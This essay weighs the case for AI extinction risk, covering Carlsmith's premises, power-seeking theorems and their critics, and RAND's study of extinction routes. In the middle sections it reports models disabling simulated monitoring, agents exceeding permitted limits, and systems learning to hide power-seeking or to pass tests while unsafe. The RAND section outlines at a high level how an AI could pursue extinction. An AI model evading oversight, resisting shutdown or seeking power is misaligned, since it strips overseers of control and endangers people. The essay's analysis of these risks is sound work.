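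John Cook and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in 2013. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011, with at least two people reading each. About 66% took no position on whether humans were causing global warming, 33% endorsed the idea and under 1% rejected it. Of those that took a position, 97% endorsed it. To check the ratings, the team also asked authors to classify their own papers, and 97% of the papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. Some critics disputed the method, particularly the decision to set aside papers that took no position, but several surveys of climate scientists have also found very high agreement.

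Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for AI extinction risk, and one would be hard to interpret. Most AI papers are about making systems work and would take no position. Suppose that, of 10,000 abstracts, 90 described the risk as serious, 10 rejected it and the rest didn't mention it. A researcher could announce 90% agreement, but this would mostly show that people who worry about the risk write more papers about it. Climate scientists who study ocean currents may leave out human causes because everyone in their field takes them for granted, whereas an AI researcher who leaves out extinction may not think about it at all.

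Climate science also has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which rates its confidence in its main findings from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings, so "likely" means at least 66% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. These ratings let readers follow how the evidence on human causes built up. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2013 it called human influence extremely likely to be the main cause, and by 2021 it considered it unequivocal that humans had warmed the planet.

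| | Human-caused warming | AI extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | Very high agreement | Most say at least 1%; wide disagreement on size |
| Refereed papers | Thousands, sorted by position | Some, but no comparable count |
| International assessments | Since 1990 | Since 2024 |
| Confidence levels | On main findings | None for loss of control |
| Government approval | Line by line, for the summaries | None |
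| Main evidence | Measurements and tested physics | Experiments on current models, and arguments about future ones |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI researchers, because whether humans have warmed the planet is a question about the past. Extinction by AI is more like the worst possible future effects of warming, about which climate scientists are much less certain. The IPCC said in its 2021 report that nobody understands ice sheets well enough to rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It gave this projection low confidence, which in IPCC usage means that the evidence is weak or conflicting, not that the event is unlikely. Governments planning coastal defences may still want to take such a rise into account.

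Experts do not agree about the risk of human extinction from AI the way they agree about the causes of global warming. The interim report in 2024 found no consensus on how likely the most serious risks were, and the 2026 edition found similar disagreement about the likelihood of loss of control. Many experts, including some of the most distinguished, consider extinction a serious possibility, while others find it implausible.

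Researchers can repeat an experiment on whether a model deceives its monitors, measure how long an agent works without help, and find that a new model does better or worse than the last. The opposite claim, that there is no science here, is therefore also wrong. But researchers lack a tested theory linking these results to the loss of control over a much more capable system, and then to everybody's death. The interim report concluded that general-purpose AI could lead to very good or very bad outcomes, a wide range that reflects how limited the evidence still is.

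Future assessors could at least use the IPCC's confidence scale, which doesn't require inventing a probability. They could state separately how confident they are that models deceive their monitors in experiments, that future models will do so in ordinary use, and that people would be unable to stop them. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which had issued its first report by the summer of 2026 according to Brookings, could do this too.

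## Whether the arguments stand without the vocabulary

Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, so counting them can't settle who is right. Anyone, whatever their opinion of AI companies, can also examine the reasons the experts give.

### When a source's motive matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, after imagining a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists could still test whether a ring explained how benzene behaves, and it did. Someone who decides that AI can't cause extinction because futurists on mailing lists were the first to discuss it is making the same mistake as someone who rejects the ring structure because Kekulé thought of it in a daydream.

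It is reasonable to ask about a source's motives when others can't easily check its claims. If a witness says she saw the defendant at the scene, the jury can't go back and look, so it matters whether she has a grudge against him. The grudge matters much less if she produces a dated photograph. OpenAI benefits when people think its models are brilliant, but that is no reason to doubt the mathematical proofs it released in 2026, because mathematicians can check them. When the company describes how an unreleased model behaved in a private test, outsiders mostly have to take its word, so its interests are relevant.

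Much of what the public heard about extinction in the autumn of 2026 was testimony. Jacob Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and anonymous employees described models that nobody outside their companies had seen. A probability given without reasoning is also testimony. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun calls it much less likely than nuclear holocaust. On their own, these statements show only how worried each man is.

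Coxon has said little about how extinction would happen. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he wrote that he needed to "work on" explaining it, and that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. People who don't already trust his judgement have little reason to accept this part of his warning.

Some sceptics also ask people to take their word. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, says the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". His reasons are that they resemble science fiction, appeal to a childish style of thinking and help the leading companies recruit, all of which could be true of a sound argument.

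The motive behind an argument still matters a little, because a person with something to sell may leave out inconvenient evidence, and a reader who can't follow the mathematics has to trust someone who can. Readers can correct for this by reading the critics as well.

### The argument in ordinary words

The main argument for worrying about AI needs none of the terms that critics call jargon:

1. People will build machines that can plan and carry out almost any task better than people can, because such machines would be useful and profitable.
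2. Some of these machines may pursue aims that differ from what their makers wanted, and the makers may not notice.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, equipment and influence, and harder to achieve after being switched off. Many machines with the wrong aims would therefore have a reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who tried to stop them.
4. People may fail to correct or stop these machines while they still can.
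5. People could therefore lose control of their future for good.

A reader who has never heard of p(doom), existential risk or superintelligence can understand each of these steps and disagree with it. The charge of jargon therefore doesn't apply to the argument, though it may be a fair criticism of people who use these terms to sound authoritative. Concluding that everyone will die requires a further step, for which the evidence is different.

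The best-known detailed version is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, and he guessed a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones were true. He gave 65% to the necessary technology being possible and affordable by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build it, and 40% to its being much harder to build systems with the right aims than systems with the wrong aims that are still attractive to use. He then gave 65% to some of those systems seeking power over people in damaging ways, 40% to this growing until humanity had lost all its power, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

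0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The probabilities he assigns to the premises are only guesses, but they give critics specific claims to dispute. Halving any one of them halves the overall estimate, and if any premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. He joined Anthropic in 2025, which might be a reason to be wary of any new estimates he makes, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true.

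### Will people build such machines?

Some of the best peer-reviewed criticism of step 1 is about speed. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Philosophical Studies* against the idea that machines will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. He pointed out that good ideas tend to become harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A single slow stage, such as building factories or waiting for experiments, can also hold up everything else. And a huge increase in computing power often produces only a modest improvement in what a program can do.

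These are good reasons to expect progress to slow eventually, but they don't show when it will. If it slows only after machines have become better than people at planning and hacking, step 1 is still true. The argument doesn't require an explosion of intelligence. Rapid improvement matters mostly to step 4, because it would leave people less time to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, compares self-improving AI to the attempt to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the parts, but after seventy years they still can't make the parts sustain one another. He argues that programs can likewise already rewrite their own coding tools and improve the algorithms used to train them, but that this is very different from a process that keeps going without human direction. He also doubts that a system built to score well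 on a given objective could invent a new way of thinking, and asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?"

This is a hard question for anyone who predicts unlimited progress, but a machine wouldn't need to discover new physics to break into a power company, and an AI laboratory employs people who can supply whatever the machines lack. Klainerman was also writing after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The limits of AI, wherever they are, evidently lie beyond some of the most difficult tasks people have attempted.

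### Would the machines have the wrong aims?

Step 2 assumes that the machines would have aims. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) puts this assumption first in her outline of the argument, then lists the gaps she sees in the argument. One economic reason to accept the assumption is that a system that pursues a goal over many steps can do more useful work than one that only answers questions. Grace also runs the ESPAI, which critics have called alarmist, so at least some of the people who take the risk seriously are looking for flaws in the case for it.

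Researchers have many small examples of machines learning the wrong aim. Sometimes the reward is badly chosen. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another agent had a sensible reward, for opening chests with keys, but it trained where keys were scarce and learned a habit that was useful only there. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

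Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that such mistakes will happen but doubts they will be bad enough. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong aims but do no harm. The argument works only if a machine cares so little about people that it would accept their permanent loss of control to get what it wants. He also thinks the old examples depend on very simple systems. Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an outdated model, whether it would do this. It refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and prevent suffering.

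This is a good reason to stop imagining a machine that takes every instruction literally. But a model may not do what it says it would, and it may understand what people want without acting accordingly. In experiments described in the International AI Safety Report, for example, some models switched off simulated monitoring. Punishing such behaviour may not cure it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues point out that gaining power often helps a system get results that its trainers reward. If the trainers punish power-seeking only when they notice it, they may teach the system to hide it.

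In 2026, AI agents exceeded their permitted limits often enough that researchers at RAND expect such misbehaviour to become "a new baseline feature" of business and national life. These incidents show that developers can't yet reliably keep their agents within bounds, but not that the agents wanted lasting power or that people couldn't have stopped them.

### Would they resist being stopped?

Nick Bostrom's peer-reviewed 2012 article gives the classic defence of step 3. He argued that machines with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, including staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is a particular result, which might have no reason to avoid being switched off if another machine would finish the job.

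Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which passed review at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. As a simple example, suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, or in room A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 1 to these states, and being switched off gets the 10 in only six of them. An agent that always finds the best long-run reward would therefore avoid being switched off in the other 18. With 999 rooms instead of three, being switched off would be best in only one case in a thousand.

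"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with only one state available can expect 1/2. If it can choose the better of two, it can expect 2/3, and if it can choose the best of *n*, it can expect *n*/(*n* + 1). More options therefore mean more power, and an agent that has been switched off has no options left. In Pac-Man, the paper's video game example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes.

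The theorems rest on the strong assumptions that the agent always makes the best possible choice, knows exactly what state it is in, and lives in a world with a finite number of states. "Most" goals means most ways of reshuffling the rewards, each counted once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say nobody yet formally understands when one agent's pursuit of power would make other agents lose theirs. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended the results to agents that don't choose optimally. Turner has since come to regard optimal agents as a misleading way to think about alignment.

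Thorstad makes three objections to the original theorems. First, he says the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and a machine could want to stay on without wanting to rule anybody. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Dmitri Gallow adds, in peer-reviewed work, that taking power away from people might reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

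Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment. Suppose that instead of an off switch, designers give the agent a way into "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where it counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so by the same counting argument, most goals would lead the agent to go there and stay. Either the shutdown problem is very easy to solve, or counting states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent would do. The second seems much more likely, since an intelligent agent that avoided being switched off would be unlikely to choose to count sheep forever.

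His third objection is the most damaging. There is one way to help an old lady across the road but many ways to harm her, such as robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. If we reshuffled a decent man's values at random, he would probably prefer one of the crimes. He is still unlikely to commit one, because his actual values aren't random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either. The theorems show that if training produced goals unrelated to what people want, most of those goals would favour staying switched on. They can't show how often training does this, so much of the argument depends on step 2.

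Christian Tarsney defends a more limited version of step 3 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argues that power helps with a wide range of goals, but that this is more likely to predict how machines behave if they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because people can still retaliate against a machine that grabs only a little power. If he is right, how dangerous a machine's aims are depends partly on how much people let it control.

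### Would people stop them in time?

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to kill them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning that AI could harm or kill many people, mainly through misuse. Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, most of them philosophers, examine such replies in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published in the refereed journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper sets out each argument in numbered steps, so readers can judge the criticisms for themselves.

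They don't think people could rely on stopping a superintelligent machine once it existed. It could make money on financial markets, break into computers, imitate people convincingly and hide copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. This is a fair reply to Schmidt, who seems to imagine a single computer with a plug. It is also close to being true by definition. If "superintelligent" means able to get round any obstacle, then people couldn't stop such a machine, but it is much less obvious that they will ever build one.

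They find Pinker's advice more promising but doubt that people would follow it. Developers would have to recognise in advance that a system would be dangerous, but new abilities have often surprised them. Then all of them would have to hold back, including those who expected to profit. No leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

Another popular argument is that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should work on those failings and not spend much on studying machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we would have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most. And if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology, and we learn nothing about AI from it. They show that these arguments don't justify ignoring the risk, but that isn't evidence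 that the risk is large. The arguments they chose are also popular ones from the media, which are easier to answer than Thorstad's.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case against step 4 in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a machine would have to do well at less important jobs before anyone let it run something important, so one that would turn the planet into paper clips because somebody asked for paper clips would have failed at simpler tasks long before. They regard machines that behave well only during tests as a serious engineering problem, which developers can work on by improving monitoring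 and limiting what each system can access.

They also distinguish intelligence from power, which people get partly from tools and institutions. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because there are limits to how well anyone can do either. A model had matched superforecasters by July 2026, so the forecasting prediction may soon be properly tested.

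Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes well how careful organisations behave. But competing companies may hand over important work before the tests are finished, and a machine that can detect when it is being tested can pass even if it is unsafe. Their remedies would help with both problems if companies adopted them. The dispute over step 4 is therefore mostly about how sensibly people will act, which mathematics can't settle.

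### From losing control to everyone's death

Even if every step of the argument is right and people lose control of advanced machines, humanity might survive. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many cases would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. A machine whose goals gave no weight to human welfare might still leave people alone if killing them took more effort than it was worth.

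Michael Vermeer of RAND led a study, published in May 2025, of whether AI could kill everyone. He describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They expected to find that no scenario was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and they looked for one that would prove them wrong. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

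RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too spread out to target directly. Burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland. Many people would die, but some would probably survive.

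Diseases were a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave about 800,000, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But an AI might use several pathogens at once. If two equally deadly ones reached everybody, and surviving one gave no protection from the other, only about 80 people would be left. Reaching everybody would be difficult, because some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way.

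Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, would make the whole planet too hot for people. An AI would have to organise this without international monitors finding out.

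The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed, so that it could finish off the survivors

They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing. The last is particularly demanding, because machines would have to run their own power stations and repair their own equipment. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that robots were improving much more slowly than software and would probably continue to, since people can copy a program almost instantly but have to build each robot.

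Some of the findings depend on present conditions. According to CityNews, the RAND team said that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of launch safeguards, but that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision. In the team's engineered-disease scenario, people still carried out the attack. An AI might also combine several methods, so showing that one would leave survivors doesn't prove that several together would.

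The study is also less informative about extinction as a side effect. None of its scenarios could happen by accident, which is why an intention to kill everyone is on the list. But people have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing their habitats. Machines that ran their own industry might do the same to people by using up farmland or changing the atmosphere. This would take a huge automated economy that nobody could shut down, so it depends even more heavily on the earlier steps, and on machines that can do without people.

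People who expect extinction often reply that nobody can be expected to describe how AI would cause it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. The comparison shows how someone could reasonably predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But the grandmaster starts with the same pieces as the beginner and needs to trap only one king. With only a king, he couldn't win however well he played. Anyone who uses the comparison is assuming that a machine would have some way to kill every last person, including those on remote islands, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

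The sceptics' case is therefore strongest on extinction. Theorems and experiments support the argument that humans could lose control of AI, and critics have challenged it in peer-reviewed work. The argument for extinction rests mainly on a few scenarios, and the RAND team found large obstacles in every one it studied. A catastrophe that left survivors might not end civilisation permanently. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, written to explain the dangers of AI, cites research in which the estimated chance of permanent collapse is extremely low, but that research doesn't cover a world in which hostile machines are still hunting the survivors.

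Vermeer, who began as a sceptic, concludes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people want its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, controlling the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, which would also make people safer from one another. He also supports funding AI safety research, because it can prevent smaller and more likely harms too.
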